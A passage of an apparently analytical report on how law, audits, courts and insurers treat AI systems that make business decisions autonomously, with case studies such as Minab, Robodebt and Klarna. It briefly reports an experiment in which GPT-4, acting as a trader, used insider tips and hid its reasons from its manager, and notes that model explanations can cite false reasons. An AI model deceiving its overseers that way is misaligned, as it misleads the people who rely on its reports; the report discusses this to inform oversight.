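Hannan and Freeman hold that even a false account can provide accountability if it is consistent. A language model can write a consistent account of almost any decision, so its explanations would probably satisfy a client who reads only one of them. An auditor who asks twice may be harder to satisfy, because Opus 5.5 often cited different evidence when it received the same request again. The firm could avoid this inconsistency by storing the first explanation and not requesting another.

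A regulator might want more because a false explanation can hide misconduct. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure, traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

A false explanation can also lead a firm to fix the wrong thing. A bank that believed Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about debt might change its debt rules and leave the effect of religion in place. If the bank used the model for 100,000 applicants, a difference of 3.7 percentage points would come to 3,700 decisions, even if every file looked reasonable on its own. The regulator could detect the difference by requiring paired tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues.

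### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The roles of Maven and Claude in the strike are still in dispute.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates this evidence by naming only AI as a cause.

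Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. In November, Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in its military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

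A good log could settle part of this dispute by showing which images Maven displayed, how old they were, whether a model suggested the target, and how long the officers spent checking it. It would not show whether the officers would have noticed the outdated information without AI. Human analysts have made similar mistakes. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps and databases, an explanation China rejected. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by November 26, so outsiders could not check any of these accounts against the records.

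## What regulators, auditors and courts require of AI decisions

A bank that lets an AI agent reject loan applications has to meet several different requirements. A regulator may ask for the log, and an auditor may want to repeat the bank's checks. The applicant is entitled to a reason, and if the rejection was unlawful, a court will look for someone to hold liable.

All of these are demands for accountability. A bank can meet them whether a person or a program made the decision, so they favor whichever firm keeps better records and gives better reasons. Other laws specify who must make a decision. If a statute reserves a decision for a doctor, an AI system may not make it, however good its records and judgment are.

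### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One group consists of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Another consists of AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. These duties matter most for autonomous operation:

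- Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26): the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26): the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
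- Monitoring and notice (Article 26): the deployer must watch how the system performs, report serious incidents, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system in decisions about them.
- Explanation (Article 86): a person whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act therefore requires a log, a reason for the decision and people responsible for it, but it does not require the firm to be able to rerun the decision. If an applicant complains after eight months, the firm may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

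Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A lender could arguably comply by having trained staff monitor automatic decisions and intervene when something looks wrong, which would still be autonomous operation as defined here. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions for some police and border work.

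None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the Annex III duties are unchanged, and that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026.

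The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. A 16-month delay is still substantial for a firm deciding now whether to remove its reviewers.

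The Omnibus also clarified a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that reaches the market before the deadline is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. This gives firms a reason to keep an old system unchanged even if a better one is available, which creates structural inertia even without members who resist change.

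### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. A lender can therefore automate most of its decisions but needs staff who can reconsider them.

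In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the two companies could have divided the work so that neither was responsible for an automated decision.

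The ruling also makes it risky to rely on nominal human review. The more closely a bank's employees follow the score, the stronger the argument that the score is the decision. An employee who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a court might well conclude that those decisions were automated.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a firm believes that an explanation would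 reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The Court requires the firm to give a reason for its decision, but the kind of reason it suggested is easiest to give if the firm can also rerun the decision with different data. A firm that uses a scoring formula can do this in seconds, but a rerun on a hosted language model may be impossible a year later.

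Lawmakers have been loosening these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 so that a firm could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, went further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can get human intervention afterwards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. An AI-run lender could therefore need different numbers of staff in London and Paris.

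### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant about a refusal, generally within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough.

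The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find these reasons in a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who barely qualified. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for income and 30 for length of credit history, while a rejected applicant got 35 and 10. The applicant fell five points short on income and 20 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason, and anyone with the formula can check that result.

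Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) Circular 2023-03 applies the same duty to lenders that use AI. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026) reports that the circular still applied in April 2026 and that, under it, "the algorithm did it" is not a valid explanation. The circular interprets the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing it would not remove the duty.

This standard is stricter than the one Hannan and Freeman described, under which a consistent account could be partly false. A language model that cites an applicant's debts when something else changed its decision would produce an unlawful notice, even if the notice looked reasonable. A loan officer who gives a false reason breaks the same rule, but the violation is harder to prove because nobody can replay the officer's decision.

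The law requires a lender to give a reason for rejecting an application, but it doesn't require the lender to be able to rerun the decision or have a human make it. A lender that uses a formula can reject applications autonomously and explain the rejections better than most loan officers could. A lender that uses a language model would be safer using it only to extract facts from the application, then using a formula to decide.

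### How US bank supervisors treat models and agents

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on how banks should control their models. It called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works. On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

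The new guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its output with what later happens, and having independent experts challenge the model. It also recommends making clear who is responsible for each stage of the model's life, and advises banks to consider the risk that several models fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

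The guidance excludes simple programs that follow fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. An AI agent that makes credit decisions is therefore not covered, although a bank's credit-scoring formula that makes the same decisions is. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced that they would ask for information about banks' use of such AI systems.

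The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the current US government term for what most people call AI, and doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people. The OCC suggests that controls should depend more on the harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has than on how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

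According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Only the first is human review as defined here. A bank may choose between them based on the possible consequences, how easily it can reverse a mistake, and how many decisions there are. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

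Morrison Foerster points out that the framework imposes no new requirements on banks. It suggests logs, testing and accountable owners, but a bank can operate autonomously without violating it. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own questions, document lists and risk levels in September for examining AI. Examiners can use either document to ask a bank hard questions, and a bank with poor answers may prefer to keep its human reviewers.

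### Evidence that a financial control worked

A financial control is a step that prevents or detects errors in a company's accounts, such as matching each invoice to an order before paying it. The auditor of a large US public company has to judge whether such controls work. Auditing Standard 2201, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, the methods are asking employees, watching them work, inspecting documents such as logs, and reperforming the control.

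When people perform a control, the auditor must also consider whether they have the authority and competence to do so. In a 2013 alert, the PCAOB's staff warned auditors that a sign-off provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. An auditor therefore should not accept approval from someone who signs off on an AI agent's output without examining it.

The standard treats fully automated controls more favorably because they do not break down through human failure. An auditor who has tested such a control once may rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the company properly restricts who can change it. Audit firms commonly test one instance of an automated control, but about 25 instances of a control that employees perform daily. The standard therefore directly rewards reproducibility, because a program that stays the same is cheaper to audit.

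An AI agent that matches invoices doesn't fit well into either category, automated control or manual control. It is software, but its results can vary from run to run and between model versions, so an auditor would have reason to test it at least as thoroughly as an employee. If the agent instead writes a fixed program to match them, the auditor can treat that program like any other automated control.

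Passing a test of 25 instances is also weak evidence. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of passing. An AI-run firm could provide much stronger evidence by rerunning all of last year's 100,000 invoices and comparing the results with answers from an independent source, which no firm could ask its clerks to do.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its controls. They can face prison for knowingly certifying a false report. The act does not require them to check any particular invoice, so the company can automate that work while they remain responsible for it.

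### AI output as evidence in a US trial

A firm may have to prove in court what its system concluded, for example that a transaction was fraudulent. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a human expert who gives such an opinion to use reliable methods. The rule also covers AI output that an expert relies on, but it does not clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, notes that the other side cannot cross-examine an AI process.

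The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the May 2026 draft, the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied them reliably to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that future AI might be able to validate itself.

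The draft requires a reason, or at least an explanation of the method, and normally a person has to give it. A log of the output would not be enough. An AI-run firm would therefore have to hire an expert for a trial, but would not need one involved in the original decision.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. The committee that supervises the rulemaking decided in June 2026 not to act on it for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. The Advisory Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials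 are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Who is liable for what software does

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

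The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found it liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal did not ask why the chatbot had given the wrong answer or suggest that an employee should have checked it. Its decision does not bind other courts, but it applied an ordinary legal principle, so an AI-run firm should expect similar results elsewhere.

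Mobley v. Workday is a discrimination lawsuit against a company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, a federal court in California let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In July 2025, it extended the claim to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a tool Workday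 had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

Mobley's case shows that consistency can create legal risk. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of managers had made decisions separately, at their own discretion. In Mobley's case, the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that all the applicants could challenge together. The two cases involved different procedures, and the preliminary standard in Mobley's is lenient. Still, a firm that replaces a thousand recruiters with one model may face one very large lawsuit instead of many small ones.

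### Decisions that people could not check

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their students' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers with low ratings. The software company SAS calculated the estimates and kept its source code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and its expert testified that nobody could verify an estimate without the company's equations, code and assumptions.

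In May 2017, a federal court ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial. Public employees with a protected interest in their jobs are entitled to due process, and the court found that these teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It rejected some of their other claims, including the argument that the system was too irrational to use. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

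The teachers needed a replay, or enough information to carry one out, but not an explanation of why the formula worked. The court did not require a principal to make the decision instead. A private employer can usually dismiss people without this kind of process, so the ruling mainly concerns governments.

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed even though its calculation was simple. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported while receiving welfare with their annual income from tax records, which it divided evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. Officials had used averaging before, but Robodebt sent people the discrepancies with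 much less human checking and required them to disprove them.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

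Robodebt used no AI. Its calculation was reproducible by anyone with the figures, and it had far less noise than a group of officials would have had. But the law required evidence that each debt existed, which the averages could not provide. People were also at fault, because they wrote the rule and ignored legal warnings. Still, an official who had looked at the woman's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing.

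### Decisions that a person must make

Courts and legislatures sometimes require a human decision for its own sake. In Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached one through a mental process. A complete log of how the computer produced the letter would not have helped him. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

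Other rules depend on the kind of decision. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a computer can issue an official decision without human involvement only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. A California law in force since 2025 prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, but an insurer run entirely by AI could not deny a claim as medically unnecessary.

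Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, also requires every corporate director to be a natural person. An AI system could prepare all the board's decisions, but the directors would still have to vote and could be liable for failing to oversee the company.

The law can also require automated decisions. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges have had to use automatic controls that block orders above preset limits before they reach the market. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 for violating this rule, among other failures. A person could not have checked its orders fast enough. The same rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, so a person is still responsible for the program that checks each order.

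### Which demands an autonomous firm can meet

| Demand | Where it applies | Autonomous operation compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| A log | EU AI Act | Usually better, if the firm sets up the logging properly |
| A replay | Audits of financial controls, the Houston case | Much better with a fixed program, less certain with a hosted model |
| A specific, accurate reason | Regulation B, Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Better with a formula, doubtful with a language model |
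| Someone to hold liable | Moffatt, Sarbanes-Oxley | Possible, because the firm and its officers remain liable |
| Human intervention on request | GDPR Article 22, UK law | Needs staff, but only for some cases |
| Human oversight | EU AI Act from December 2027 | Needs trained staff, but generally not for every decision |
| A human decision | EU biometric matches, California insurance denials | Impossible |

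Requirements to log, replay and explain decisions should select for firms that use fixed programs for routine decisions and language models for the surrounding work. Such firms can document and repeat their decisions more completely than an office of human clerks. A firm that lets a language model decide each case can usually produce a log, but may be unable to repeat the decision or prove why the model made it, so it may meet these requirements no better than a firm that uses people.

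Improving the AI does not help a firm comply with laws that require a human decision. These laws protect human work even if people are less accurate than the AI, but they currently cover a small share of business decisions, mostly those that can seriously harm someone. A legislature can repeal them, as the UK's loosening of its privacy law suggests, and a firm that had kept human reviewers only to comply could then remove them immediately.

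## Predictions about autonomous firms and the market evidence so far

The law allows firms to automate most business decisions, so competition will largely determine how many firms remove their human reviewers. Researchers disagree about which firms competition will favor, partly because they assume different levels of AI reliability.

### Competition that removes people

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they differ from one another, each new version resembles earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. In its scenario, companies hand over more and more work to AI because it is "cheaper, more efficient, and more reliable than human labor". People check the output carefully at first, but stop after months or years with nothing to correct. Companies that resist lose out to competitors that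 adopt AI. The scenario, which Hendrycks calls speculative, assumes that AI is reliable.

A clean record can also be luck. Suppose 1,000 firms each have an agent that handles 100 cases a day and makes a severe error in one case out of 50,000 on average. Each agent handles 36,500 cases a year, so about 480 of the firms will have no severe errors in the first year. If those 480 firms then dismiss their reviewers, they can expect about 350 uncaught severe errors in total in the second year.

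Those errors would not necessarily put the firms at a disadvantage. If a reviewer costs $3 per case and catches half of the severe errors, review costs each firm $109,500 and prevents about 0.37 severe errors a year. Review pays for itself only if a severe error costs more than $300,000. If the error costs less, a firm that drops review makes more money on average, though its results vary more.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they cannot compete. Most of their reasons concern cost and speed. A firm can copy an AI system but has to train each person for years, and employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that largely don't apply to AI. Firms may also stop training people for work they expect to automate. Human workers would then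 become less capable before AI had replaced them, and there would be fewer competent reviewers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

Most of this could be predicted from cost alone, since a firm has reason to replace people wherever AI does similar work for less. If AI were also more consistent than people, it would have an advantage even at the same cost, because some clients pay for certainty. If AI is less consistent, Hannan and Freeman's premise counts against the prediction, and the savings have to be large enough to outweigh the inconsistency.

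### Reliability as a brake on autonomy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". A system has to prove reliable in minor work before a company trusts it with anything important, and the company has to reorganize around it. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

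Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other kinds of control to survive, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and limits on what a system can access. A firm with only these controls operates autonomously by the definitions used here, even though people are in charge of it. The two sides therefore disagree less about human review of each decision than about whether firms will keep control of the system as a whole.

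Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the market, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left it. They believe safety caused much of this difference, though with so few companies it is hard to rule out other causes, such as funding. Waymo's later ban from California's freeways also fits their view.

They also describe social media as an industry where this did not happen. Companies compete to recommend more addictive content, and people struggle to show that a particular product harmed them. So competition rewards reliability only if someone notices the failures and blames the right firm. A customer will usually notice a missing refund, but someone who receives mediocre legal advice may never find out.

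Liability makes errors expensive, so even a firm that cared only about its average costs would be careful with AI. The reliability premise adds to this explanation only if clients avoid an erratic supplier even when it would fully compensate them for every loss.

### Autonomy in narrowly defined roles

Competition might instead favor firms that automate some work completely and keep people in the rest. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, consider autonomous operation acceptable when

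expected benefit > insurance premium + cost of controls + remaining risk.

A person should review an action beforehand only if the review prevents more expected loss than it costs. If a review costs $3, as in the earlier example, an agent would issue $30 refunds alone but ask before sending $1 million to a supplier, even if it made errors equally often in both tasks. Review would prevent an expected loss of $10 on each supplier payment and far less than a cent on each refund.

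An ordinary cost calculation already predicts this division of work. The reliability premise enters through the insurance premium, which Xu and colleagues calculate as

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅.

Here θ is the insurer's margin on expected losses, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is what the insurer charges for that risk. In the earlier example, both systems' mistakes cost an average of ten cents a task. CVaR₉₅ is $1 for the system that makes a $1 mistake in every tenth task and $2 for the one that makes a $100 mistake in every thousandth. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the premium is 22 cents a task for the first system and 32 cents for the second. The second system's owner pays ten cents more per task because its results are less predictable.

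Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because its past actions resemble its future ones only under those conditions. They consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable on its own. For simulated customers, prices based on the customer and the agent's recorded actions were wrong by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for prices based only on the product. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, the proposed controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR₉₅) by 72%. However, no history of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet, so the researchers used their own rules to set the size of the losses. The results therefore show that the method is workable, but not that it would predict real losses.

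### What insurers exclude

Insurers have to price the risk of failure, so their decisions could become some of the best evidence on these predictions. Until recently, many business policies covered losses from AI only because they did not mention it, which the industry calls silent coverage.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest, which removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including those that protect company directors. It applies to any use of AI and to failing to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

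The main worry is correlated errors. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass a whole defective batch and cause thousands of identical claims. The danger is greater when many companies share a model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers.

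Insurers normally reduce their risk by covering many clients, but this works poorly if the clients all fail together. Suppose the average claim per client is $1,000 in a normal year, but a fault in a shared model raises it to $100,000 in one year out of 100. If q is the probability of a bad year, then with very many clients the standard deviation of the average claim approaches

√(q(1 − q)) × (average claim in a bad year − average claim in a normal year) ≈ $9,850.

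This is about five times the expected claim of $1,990, and adding more clients will not reduce it further. Using different models may not help either. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which bookkeeping agents at several companies all copy the same faulty published example. Their tests pass because they are based on that example too.

The exclusions are weak evidence against autonomous operation because they depend on whether a loss arose from AI, so a firm can lose its cover even if a person approved every output. Much of the litigation behind them also has little to do with unreliable work. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, with patents and copyright among the largest categories. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions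 did not know how many insurers were using them.

The scope of the exclusions is also unclear. If a model writes a fixed refund program and the program later fails, lawyers could argue about whether the loss arose from generative AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

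### Policies written for AI

Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 14 such products and additions to existing policies, and six kinds of exclusion. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched AI liability cover with backing from the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) followed in July. Apollo ibott concentrates on autonomous systems and takes part in a program that insures autonomous vehicles for Uber. The study relied largely on insurers' public statements, so it cannot show which claims they would pay.

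Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should base prices on tests of each system and on its safeguards rather than wait for years of claims data, because agents change too fast for old claims to predict new ones. They think cover worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030. A firm with a steadier agent would then pay lower premiums even before anything went wrong, so insurance pricing would select directly for reliability. Trout works for AIUC and so has an interest in this outcome, although the report's many other contributors include people from established insurers and universities.

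The market for AI-specific insurance is probably still too small to have much effect on which firms survive. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, as saying that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies."

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case. It introduced a customer service chatbot in early 2024 and said the chatbot did the work of 700 people, but in 2025 it announced that it would hire human agents again. Accounts of the reason conflict. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands*, citing Forbes, reports that the AI had made service worse. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, denied any retreat. According to OODA Loop, he told an interviewer that the chatbot still handled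 about 1.3 million requests a month and that the new staff were for higher-end conversations.

The chatbot's share of the work kept growing. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna also said that customer service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years while customers remained as satisfied as before, Finextra reports. These are the company's own figures, from a period when it was trying to attract investors.

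By February 2026, Klarna had more than halved its workforce since 2022, mostly by not replacing people who left, and its share price had fallen about 59% since it went public in September 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 12% and the net loss shrank, as Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports. But profit was lower than investors had expected, and the company's outlook disappointed them, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). We cannot tell whether the chatbot helped or hurt these results, because they also depend on how many shoppers pay their debts. Klarna now uses both AI and people for customer service, and CX Foundation (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski does not expect AI to replace human customer service completely.

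The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. It cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI bot, then withdrew the cuts within weeks, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The bank had expected fewer calls but received more. Quartz (2026) reports that an AI system at IBM handled about 94% of human resources requests but could not resolve the other 6%, some of which required ethical judgment. According to EMARKETER, Ford is rehiring hundreds of engineers because of quality problems with the AI systems that replaced them.

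In all these cases, the company changed course and survived. This is adaptation, which Hannan and Freeman distinguished from selection. The Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision easily because the decision was recent. A firm that had worked without people for ten years would have nobody to call back. As with incident reports, well-known cases probably overstate how often automation fails.

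Early evidence suggests that companies often reverse AI-related job cuts. In a February 2026 survey by Careerminds, a company that helps employers with layoffs, about two thirds of organizations that had made such cuts had already rehired for at least a quarter of the roles, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. Gartner also says that broader economic conditions, not just automation, influenced most recent cuts, so some of these companies may rehire because business has improved, whether or not AI disappointed them.

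### How firms use AI and where they hesitate

Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organizations regularly use AI. That figure includes uses such as an employee drafting emails with a chatbot, so it shows little about autonomous operation.

Firms seem more cautious about letting AI act alone. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that unreliability slows adoption. But the surveys did not cover which decisions a person has to approve, which would be the best evidence for mixed forms. Xu and colleagues write that organizations often keep human approval so that someone is accountable for a costly mistake.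 If so, better AI would not be enough to persuade them to drop human approval, but they might drop it if an insurer or supplier accepted the liability.

A Gartner (2026) survey of 321 customer service leaders found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents more responsibilities. The survey took place in the fall of 2025, so these plans were based on weaker models than the current ones.

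### Separating selection from adoption

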